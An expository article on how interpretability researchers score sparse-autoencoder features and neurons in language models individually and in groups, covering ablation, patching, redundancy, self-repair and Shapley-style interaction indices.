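# Evaluating groups of interpretability features together

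## What is a feature, and how is a single one scored?

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms people can follow. A common approach breaks the network's internal activity into thousands of small units called features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns or legal language. Researchers mostly score these features individually, but then use several together to explain how a model reaches an answer, remove a bias from the model or steer its output. Evaluating features as a group means measuring their combined effect and comparing it with what their individual scores would predict.

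### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation vector. Each layer updates that vector, and at the end the model has a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The layers contain neurons, each holding a single number. Some neurons track one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they track more than one. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the AI company Anthropic's account of its own research, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

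The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, is superposition, meaning that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and found superposition whenever the features were rare enough. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Each feature can therefore have its own direction, with some interference between features. This interference does little harm because rare features are seldom active at the same time. In one of the toy networks, five features share two dimensions and form a pentagon. When features share dimensions in this way, a single neuron responds partly to several of them. Elhage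 and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, when the features are at right angles to one another but their directions don't line up with the neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the model under study. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector *x* and computes a much longer list of numbers *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each number by a fixed direction *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and adds up the results:

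*x* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b* + *e*

Here *zᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* on this input, *dᵢ* is the direction that the feature writes into the model, *b* is a constant vector, and *e* is the error, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training reduces the error while keeping the number of nonzero activations small, by either penalizing the activations or capping how many can be nonzero. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a made-up example of the intended result. On the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might split the vector into a "personal pronoun" feature, an "indirect object" feature and a "playing sports" feature.

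An SAE's dictionary, the full set of features it has learned, is large. The dictionaries for the model GPT-2 in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) hold about 32,000 features for a vector of 768 numbers. The error term is not negligible. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that it accounts for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of *x* in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small open model.

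The features are often much cleaner than neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted a large number of interpretable ones from a one-layer language model. One feature in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) fires only on apostrophes, though not on all of them; two others in the same work cover the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". (How one concept comes to be spread over several features is a problem of its own.)

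However, the case against neurons has weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer, just after the nonlinear function, whereas earlier comparisons had used the layer's output. About a hundred of these neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a singular or a plural verb, which is about the same as the number of SAE features required. Neurons also have no error term. Most work on groups still uses SAE features, but the problem of joint effects is the same for both.

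### Scoring a feature by its explanation

The standard verbal score is the automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from a description of it in words. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used pipeline for it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For a given feature, they then showed a language model (the explainer) 40 snippets of 32 tokens each in which the feature fired, with the active tokens marked, and had it write a short explanation. Finally, a language model acting as the scorer used the explanation to predict where the feature was active in other snippets.

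The scorer's task has several versions. In **simulation**, the oldest, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. In **detection**, it is given a whole snippet and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In **fuzzing**, it is given a snippet with some tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. Paulo and colleagues preferred the yes-or-no versions because SAE features are sparse. Fewer than 60 were active at a time in the dictionaries they studied, so predicting a feature's activation is mostly a matter of predicting whether it fires at all. Detection was also cheaper, at an estimated $588 per 100,000 features, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation with the same scorer.

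One feature in their examples has the explanation "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" and scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, whose explanation covers almost any noun for a person, place, idea or concept, scores 0.68 and 0.56, where guessing would score 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 81 explanations and found decent rank correlations, 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied parts of the pipeline that ought not to matter and measured what share of the variance in scores came from stable differences between features. When only the wording of the explanations changed, that share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection on the paper's two models, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. So fuzzing matched human judgement better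 in the first experiment but depended more on phrasing in the second. Drawing a new random sample of activating texts lowered detection's share to 0.18 and 0.07, and the ten best features under one sample overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would produce. Averages over many features held up well, but the score of a single feature deserves much less confidence.

Part of the trouble may be the explanation, which adds a step between the feature and its score. Paulo and Belrose (2025) skipped this step in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They showed people four snippets on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

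A more basic limit of all these tests is that they measure whether someone can predict when a feature fires, and a feature can be easy to describe even if the model never uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Scoring a feature by intervention

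The causal score is based on a **readout**, a single number that measures the model's behaviour. For the prompt "The parents", a natural readout is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The experimenter changes the feature's activation, runs the remaining layers as usual, and records how much the readout changes.

Ablating a feature means removing its contribution to the activation vector. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* does this in the simplest way, by subtracting only *zᵢdᵢ* from the vector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead replaces the vector with the SAE's reconstruction, with the feature changed and the error *e* added back. For a single layer, the two methods are equivalent. Both keep the part of the vector that the SAE cannot explain, so that part still affects the readout.

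Experimenters also have to choose what to put in the feature's place:

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over some dataset.
- **Patching** sets it to the value it takes on another input, for instance "The parent" in place of "The parents". Another name for this is resample ablation.

For ordinary model components, the zero point is arbitrary, and zeroing can put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation and patching keep the model closer to its normal states. But as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve the rest.

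*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. **Noising** inserts a value from a corrupted run into an intact one to see what breaks the behaviour, and **denoising** inserts a value from the intact run into the corrupted one to see what restores it. Neither result implies the other. If the intact prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in", noising a component tests whether the model needs it to answer "Rome", and denoising tests whether restoring it is enough to bring "Rome" back.

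In **steering**, the experimenter uses the same method to set a feature to a value it would not otherwise have, often a high one, and looks for a change in the output.

Hypothetical feature 700 in a dictionary fires on "parents", "teachers" and "nurses", and the explainer labels it "plural nouns for people". The scorer then uses this label to predict whether the feature fires in each of twenty new snippets, ten in which it does and ten in which it doesn't. It correctly picks nine of the ten snippets in which the feature fires and wrongly picks two of the others. It is therefore right on 17 of the 20 snippets, which gives a detection score of 0.85.

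The causal score uses the prompt "The parents". On this prompt, the readout ("are" minus "is") equals 3.0, and feature 700 has an activation of 4.

| Intervention on feature 700 | Activation | Readout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| Mean ablation | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Patching from "The parent" (noising) | 0.5 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| Steering | 8.0 | 3.7 | +0.7 |

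For denoising, the experimenter starts from "The parent", where the readout is −2.0, and raises the feature from 0.5 to 4. Suppose the readout rises to −1.6. The swap in the other direction lowered the readout by 0.7, but this one raises it by only 0.4, because the rest of the network is in a different state. So even a single feature's effect depends on the replacement value and on the run.

A feature can also score well on the verbal measure and poorly on the causal one, or the reverse. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its detection score was poor (0.6) because no simple description fits the texts that activate it. Among the features they tested in the same layer, those with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to explain by their effects on the output.

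### From one feature to several

Removing a second imagined feature, number 701, on its own lowers the readout by 0.6. Removing both features takes exactly *z*₇₀₀*d*₇₀₀ + *z*₇₀₁*d*₇₀₁ out of the activation vector, because the decoder only adds up the features' contributions. If their effects on the readout also added up, removing both would lower it by 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

The effect of removing two features together need not equal the sum of their separate effects, because the later layers are not linear. They rescale the vector by its overall size, pass it through functions that flatten some inputs and not others, and multiply parts of it together. Consider a later neuron that stays at zero until its input exceeds 1 and then outputs the excess. If two features each supply an input of 1, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either feature lowers the output to 0, a drop of 1. Removing both also lowers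 it to 0, so the joint drop is 1, while the separate drops add up to 2.

A group is additive if its joint effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects, and interaction is the difference between the joint effect and that sum. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) frame the problem this way in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, and study it by removing many subsets of a group and measuring the readout each time. They argue that evaluations of reconstruction, sparsity or feature interpretability cannot establish when it is safe to combine features that were studied separately.

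What counts as a group depends on what people want to do with it. The simplest kind is the set of features active on one prompt. Ma and colleagues take the 16 most active features at one layer and one token, so each prompt gives a new group. Clusters are more lasting groups of features that belong together across many texts, because their directions are close or because they tend to fire on the same inputs. It is natural to want one joint explanation for a cluster. Neurons can be grouped in similar ways, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for sets of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

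A circuit is a set of features, usually spread over many layers, that together produce some behaviour, along with the connections between them. For Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses one dictionary per layer, for a total of 425,984 features. Roughly 10,700 to 31,100 of these differ between the two inputs of a given example, which makes them candidates for the circuit.

Finally, there are lists that someone draws up for a purpose. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then picked out the features the classifier relied on that seemed irrelevant to the task, and ablated them all. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of tests for SAEs, automates this procedure by ranking features with a classifier trained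 to recognise gender. Another of its tests clamps features that fire on dangerous biology to negative values and checks that the model loses that knowledge while keeping its knowledge of history and geography. Steering lists also push several features at once. The automated gender test scores each feature separately but ablates the top-ranked ones together, so its choice of features already relies on separate scores being a good guide to a joint effect.

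## When do single-feature scores mislead about a group?

To see how separate scores can mislead about a joint effect, take two features, A and B, and a readout that equals 4 when both are active and 0 when neither is. The later layers could combine the two in different ways:

- **OR**: either feature alone gives the full 4.
- **AND**: the readout is 4 only when both are active, and otherwise 0.
- **ADDER**: each feature gives 2.

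An experimenter who starts with both features active and then ablates them would see these drops in the readout:

| Gate | Removing A | Removing B | Sum of the two | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| ADDER | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Removing both features lowers the readout by 4 in every case, but the single-feature scores range from 0 to 4. In the OR gate, A and B each score 0, so anyone who discards low-scoring features will discard the whole mechanism. In the AND gate, removing either feature alone lowers the readout by the full 4, so the two scores add up to 8, twice the joint effect. The neuron described earlier, which outputs only the excess of its input over 1, behaves like an AND gate. The single scores add up to the joint effect only in the ADDER gate.

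### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability methods systematically miss OR gates. His first premise is that scoring by intervention rests on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973. On this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause but not without it.

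This test fails under overdetermination, where several causes are present at once and each is sufficient alone. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the breaking depends on neither rock, and the test implies that neither one caused it.

Such coincidences are rare in everyday life, but Mueller's third premise is that redundancy is common in neural networks. Each layer has many neurons acting at once, and some probably have similar effects. People can also prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. He imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts country names. If either input alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum, ablating just one input barely changes the third neuron's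 activation. Mueller concludes that ablating one component at a time probably misses more causes than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many or which kinds.

A related problem is preemption, where one cause acts and suppresses a backup. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. In a network, A would produce the readout and suppress B, and B would take over if A were removed. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find A but miss B until A was removed. That is true only if B is an imperfect substitute, because if B takes over completely, removing A doesn't change the readout either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) accordingly treats overdetermination and preemption as two patterns in which a test on a single cause fails.

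Complete preemption therefore produces the same drops as the OR gate, 0 for removing A or B alone and 4 for removing both. An experimenter can distinguish the two by removing A while holding B at its value from the intact run. The readout then stays at 4 in the OR gate, because B was already active, but falls to 0 under preemption, because B was silent and is kept silent.

Mueller also points out that dependence doesn't always carry along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a feature can affect a later feature without measurably changing the output. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists, which included a "next item" feature with no apparent source among earlier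 features. Mueller repeated their method using that feature's activation as the readout. He found number detectors in the lowest layer, then features for sequences of numbers, then features for increasing sequences. Scores based only on the final output can therefore miss features from which other members of a group are built.

### Two objections and a concession

Mueller argues that the causes missed by single-feature scores may not be random. This is his reply to the objection that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single-feature scores will hide those kinds in particular. He doesn't measure which kinds these might be, so his argument is a reason to check for a bias but doesn't show that one exists.

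Single-feature scores can mislead about redundant features even when each feature has a measurable effect. Networks are continuous, unlike the all-or-nothing example of rocks and bottles, so removing a redundant component should still change the output slightly. But Mueller points out that researchers usually apply a cutoff to these effects when they build a circuit, so each component is either kept or discarded. Suppose the readout is 4 with both A and B, 3.5 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. Removing one feature lowers the readout by only 0.5, so a cutoff of 1 discards both, although removing them together lowers it by 4. A full ranking without a cutoff would show the two small effects, but it would place A and B below any feature that independently adds 1 to the readout, so it would still mislead about the pair.

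Mueller also concedes that, at the time, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although examples of preemption were known. There was only evidence that overdetermination was possible and that redundancy in general was common. He thought that when several components have the same effect, their contributions would often add up, in which case each component can be discovered on its own. It therefore remained unclear whether the OR gate is a frequent problem or a mostly theoretical one.

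### Finding the gates in a language model

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for the three gates in GPT-2 small by comparing noising with denoising. The two methods give different results for A and B because, when one feature is tested, the other is intact under noising but damaged under denoising.

| Gate | Drop when noising one feature | Rise when denoising one feature |
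|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 2 |

Noising one member of an AND gate breaks the gate, so noising reveals both members. Noising one member of an OR gate doesn't change the readout, because the other member keeps it at 4. Denoising has the reverse problem, because restoring one member of an OR gate brings back the readout, but restoring one member of an AND gate has no effect while the other is still noised.

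Some search methods recover part of an OR gate by noising. A greedy search goes through the connections in a network one at a time and permanently removes those that don't seem to matter. If it tests A first, removing A changes nothing, so A stays out. Removing B then has an effect of 4, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two components. For the OR gate, a greedy search found one of the two, and so did a method that learns which connections to keep. A gradient-based method, which estimates each effect with everything else still active, found neither.

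Heimersheim and Nanda had already recommended using both noising and denoising, and Mueller agreed. Chen and colleagues used this idea to sort connections by running each search method once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the two circuits. They classed connections found only in the noising circuit as AND, those found only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those found in both as ADDER. To find a single circuit that includes all three types, they combined the noising and denoising effects into one criterion.

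The connections ran between feed-forward layers and attention heads (components that move information from one token to another), so this was not a test of SAE features. The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI)**: completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than**: completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.
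- **Syntactic agreement**: completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves".

On IOI, Chen and colleagues checked the sorting by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one. This is close to the demonstration that Mueller found missing, but it is a little circular because the sorting used the same kind of intervention as the check.

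The heads' jobs are more independent evidence, because the sorting did not use them. Earlier work on IOI had identified what many of the heads do. Inputs to the OR gates almost always came from heads with the same job, as one would expect if they were interchangeable, while inputs to the AND gates tended to come from heads with different jobs. For instance, a head that continues repeated patterns needed input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that track the previous token.

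The circuits also became more stable. Chen and colleagues built 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted how many connections differed between pairs. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, pairs found by the greedy method differed by about 22 more connections on average with noising alone than with both directions combined, and pairs found by the learned-mask method differed by about 90 more. This fits the idea that noising picks an arbitrary member of each OR gate.

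It is much harder to say how common each gate is, because the proportions depend so heavily on the search method that they can't be taken as a property of GPT-2. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three types. The gradient-based and learned-mask methods found far fewer OR connections, and the learned mask also found few AND connections, which left ADDER as by far the most common type. ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output.

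The sorting also works only if the noising and denoising circuits are similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include some ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the procedure will misclassify them as AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, the procedure will misclassify ADDER connections as OR. Chen and colleagues call this misalignment. They measured it on IOI by fixing the noising circuit at 100 connections and varying the denoising circuit from 60 to 140, and found the misalignment acceptable when the sizes were about equal. From then on they assumed that equal sizes were best. But if two circuits are exactly the same size, each must have the same number of connections that the other lacks, so the assumption leads to equal numbers of AND and OR connections regardless of the model.

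### Other evidence since 2024

Later work suggests that the choice between noising and denoising can matter a great deal. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term, which measures how far the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. AND and OR gates are special cases. The paper also compares rankings of all the attention heads in several models by each effect. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by a single word, the rank correlation was 0.996. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names and 0.509 when it differed more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on IOI was as low as 0.15.

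The interaction term is zero if the later layers act linearly between the two states, and it tends to be small if the two prompts produce similar activations. So agreement between the two rankings may only mean that the prompts were very similar. Using denoising alone doesn't solve the problem, because it gives scores near zero to heads that matter only in combination with others, as in an AND gate.

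Mueller suggested developing methods on toy models with overdetermination built in, but many existing toy models are unsuitable for this. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined 129 small benchmark transformers compiled from known programs and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. The compiler gives each variable its own directions, so effects usually add up. A method could therefore do well on such benchmarks and still fail on OR gates. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which patching any single component is sufficient for the behaviour but no single component is necessary. These cases prove that the pattern is possible, but not that it occurs in trained models.

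*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative explanations within a group were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If this holds more widely, single-neuron scores may be most misleading on inputs where the model is unsure. But zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons, so whether a neuron looks redundant also depends on what replaces its activation.

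Redundancy can also come from the choice of unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a feature that the model used but that training had spread over many units, so ablating individual units changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper recommends ablating the feature's direction, which removes it from all the units at once. An SAE feature already has its own direction, which should help, but only if other features in the dictionary don't carry the same information.

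### Self-repair

The best-documented case of preemption comes from the IOI task. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that took over when the researchers ablated the name movers. The same year, McGrath and colleagues reported that later layers compensate for the ablation of a whole layer, which they called the Hydra effect. The general term for this kind of compensation is self-repair.

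In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups hide the effect of ablating the name movers. They used the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, which was 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating all three name movers lowered this difference by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their intact values during the ablation lowered the difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

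Gong and colleagues also prove that no score computed for one component in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because both are inactive and ablating either does nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40 per cent, so the method was finding backups for the name movers in particular. However, it only works if someone already knows which components to remove first.

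Backups can distort even a comparison between whole groups. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored the name movers as one group and the backups as another by noising. The backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. When they also held components further downstream at their intact values, so that those components couldn't compensate, the name movers scored higher, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

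Single-head scores can be badly wrong about a particular group and still produce a decent ranking on average. *Slaying the Hydra* also introduces a method that learns which heads matter by scoring whole sets of them. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, the paper measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the method's top-ranked heads are removed, giving extra weight to small sets. With one configuration per model, the method averaged 0.65, while single-head noising averaged 0.64, provided heads were ranked by signed effect rather than absolute size. Holding all the eligible downstream heads fixed during training made the method's results worse on GPT-2 and Llama.

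Researchers also disagree about what self-repair is. It is usually described as a backup switching on when the main component fails, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that nothing switches on. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured the contribution of components further downstream. That contribution should stay flat and then rise if a component switches on, but follow a straight line if the component always responds in proportion to the change.

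They found mostly linear relationships between the core signal and the downstream components' contributions to the verdict. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those contributed less as the core signal grew stronger. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the settings in between fairly well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On this view, removing the core only releases opposition that was already there. The result holds only within the normal range of activations, and the components were neurons and other directions in the weights, chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity. But the IOI backups also fit this view. They already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not dormant, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers.

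Even linear self-repair makes single-feature scores misleading. Suppose feature A sits in an early layer and adds 3 to the readout. Feature B sits in a later layer and adds 2.5 minus half of A's contribution, which comes to 1, so the readout is 4. Removing A lowers the readout by only 1.5, because B's contribution rises to 2.5. Removing B lowers it by 1. The single scores add up to 2.5, but removing both features lowers the readout by 4. This can happen only if the features are in different layers. Ablating one feature in an SAE cannot change the activations of others in the same SAE, because the experimenter computes all of them before subtracting any. In a circuit that spans many layers, ablating an early feature can change the activations of later ones.

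### Tests on SAE features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated SAE features in pairs and triplets in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured the effect on feature activations in a later layer. For pairs of features related to the same biological process, the joint effect was typically 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects. For triplets it was 0.59 times the sum. After two features of a triplet were removed, removing the third usually changed very little. Only 7 of 5,000 measured effects were larger than the sum.

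Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with each feature carrying a copy of the same information, but the gates suggest a different reading. If the features were interchangeable copies, ablating one would do little and ablating all of them would do much more than the sum of the individual effects, as in the OR gate. An AND gate produces a joint effect below that sum, with a ratio of joint effect to sum of 0.5 for a pair and 0.33 for a triplet. The measured ratios lie between these values and 1, the ratio for simple addition. They are good evidence that single-feature scores overstate the joint effect in these groups, but they are also evidence against overdetermination there.

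*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied SAE features in GPT-2 that fire when a particular name is the right answer on the IOI task. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was correct, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The study calls these features contributory but not necessary, and infers that the network has redundant pathways. But ablating one member of an ADDER gate would also cause a partial drop. To establish redundancy, an experimenter would have to ablate the feature together with its suspected backup and find that the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops.

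## How is interaction within a group measured?

For two features, an experimenter can compare the drop in the readout when both are removed with the sum of the drops when each is removed alone. This comparison is not enough for larger groups. A group of 16 features contains 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets, and two features whose effects add up in the intact model may still interact once some of the other 14 are removed. Researchers therefore measure the readout on many subsets and summarize the results in a few numbers. Most of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff among players who can form different coalitions. In this case, the players are features and the payoff is the readout.

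### The response to a subset

Call the group *N* and pick a subset *S* of it. Keep the features in *S*, remove the other members of the group, hold everything else fixed, run the remaining layers and read the output. The result is the response *g*(*S*). For an SAE at one layer, Ma and colleagues define the altered activation vector as

*x*(*S*) = *x* − (the sum of *zᵢdᵢ* over all members of *N* outside *S*)

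When *S* is the whole group, nothing is subtracted, so *g*(*N*) is the intact model's readout. When *S* is empty, every member is subtracted, so *g*(∅) is the readout that the remaining features and the SAE's error produce. "Everything else fixed" applies only to the activation vector at that layer. Later layers can still respond to the change, so *g* includes any self-repair there.

Ma and colleagues decided against building the vector from the kept features alone because the discarded part of the vector can affect behaviour too. Without that part, even the full group would give the readout of a partial reconstruction instead of the original model. Holding that part fixed also lets them compare different SAEs from the same starting point.

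### The pairwise difference

For two features A and B, the basic measure of interaction is

Δ(AB) = *g*(AB) − *g*(A) − *g*(B) + *g*(∅)

The first and third terms give the effect of adding A when B is present. The other two give the effect of adding A when B is absent, with the sign reversed. The pairwise difference therefore measures how much B's presence changes A's effect. It is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 for the OR gate described earlier, 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +4 for the AND gate, and 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the ADDER. A negative value means that the features can substitute for each other, and a positive value means that each has a larger effect when the other is present.

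The sign of the pairwise difference is easy to get wrong because ablation experiments start from the full group. The joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops equals −Δ(AB). In the OR gate, the joint drop exceeds that sum by 4, so the pairwise difference is −4. Kendiukhov's joint effects in Geneformer fell short of the sum, so they correspond to positive pairwise differences.

In a larger group, the pairwise difference also depends on the background, meaning the other members that are present. Suppose the readout is 4 whenever at least one of A, B and C is present. With C absent, A and B form an ordinary OR gate, and their difference is −4. With C present, the readout is 4 regardless of A and B, and their difference is 0. The change from one background to the other is the third-order difference:

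Δ(ABC) = *g*(ABC) − *g*(AB) − *g*(AC) − *g*(BC) + *g*(A) + *g*(B) + *g*(C) − *g*(∅)

Here it equals 0 − (−4) = 4. The difference for a set of any size adds up *g* over all its subsets, with a plus sign if the number of missing members is even and a minus sign if it is odd. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that any response can be rebuilt exactly by adding these differences, measured with no other features present. The OR gate, for instance, has differences of 4 for A, 4 for B and −4 for the pair, which sum to the readout of 4. However, a group of 16 features has 65,536 differences, one for every subset, so computing all of them doesn't simplify anything.

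### The Shapley value

The best-known summary is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which gives one number per feature. Start with the whole group removed and add its members back one at a time, in random order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the readout at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a group of *K* features, this is

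φ(*i*) = the sum, over all subsets *S* without *i*, of |*S*|! (*K* − |*S*| − 1)! / *K*! × [*g*(*S* with *i*) − *g*(*S*)]

where |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. In the OR gate, whichever feature comes first gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each averages 2. In the AND gate, the feature that comes second gets the 4, and each again averages 2. In the ADDER, each gets 2 in either order. The Shapley values are therefore 2 and 2 for all three gates.

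The Shapley value is the only score for individual features that satisfies four requirements, or axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to *g*(*N*) − *g*(∅). Symmetry requires features with interchangeable roles to get equal scores, and the dummy axiom requires a feature that never changes the readout to get a score of zero. Linearity requires each feature's score for the sum of two readouts to equal the sum of its scores for the two readouts.

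Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, use a formula in which the Shapley value splits every interaction evenly among its members. This is why the two gates have the same Shapley values. In the OR gate, A has an effect of 4 on its own and takes half of the pair's −4 interaction, so its Shapley value is 2. In the AND gate, A has no effect on its own and takes half of the pair's +4 interaction, which is also 2. Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can answer every question about a class of models only if none of the models contains interactions. They suggest fitting a purely additive model to the same task and trusting Shapley values only if that model performs about as well as the original. Their theorem is about a model's inputs, but the even split holds for any *g*.

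### Indices for pairs and larger sets

An interaction index scores sets of features as well as single features. The four axioms extend naturally to sets, but many indices now satisfy all of them instead of just one. Each of the three best-known indices is defined by adding a further requirement, and one also drops the efficiency axiom.

Grabisch and Roubens proposed the **Shapley interaction index** in 1999. To score a pair of features, A and B, it treats them as one player, puts all the players in random order, and takes the pairwise difference with the players before the pair present. The index is the average over all orders, and larger sets work the same way. Its distinguishing property is the recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal A's Shapley value when B is always present minus A's Shapley value when B is always absent. The index doesn't satisfy efficiency, which would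 require the scores to add up to the group's whole effect. The single features' scores are their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to that effect, so adding the pair scores usually makes the total too high or too low. In the OR gate, the scores are 2, 2 and −4, which sum to 0, whereas the group's effect is 4. In the AND gate, they sum to 8.

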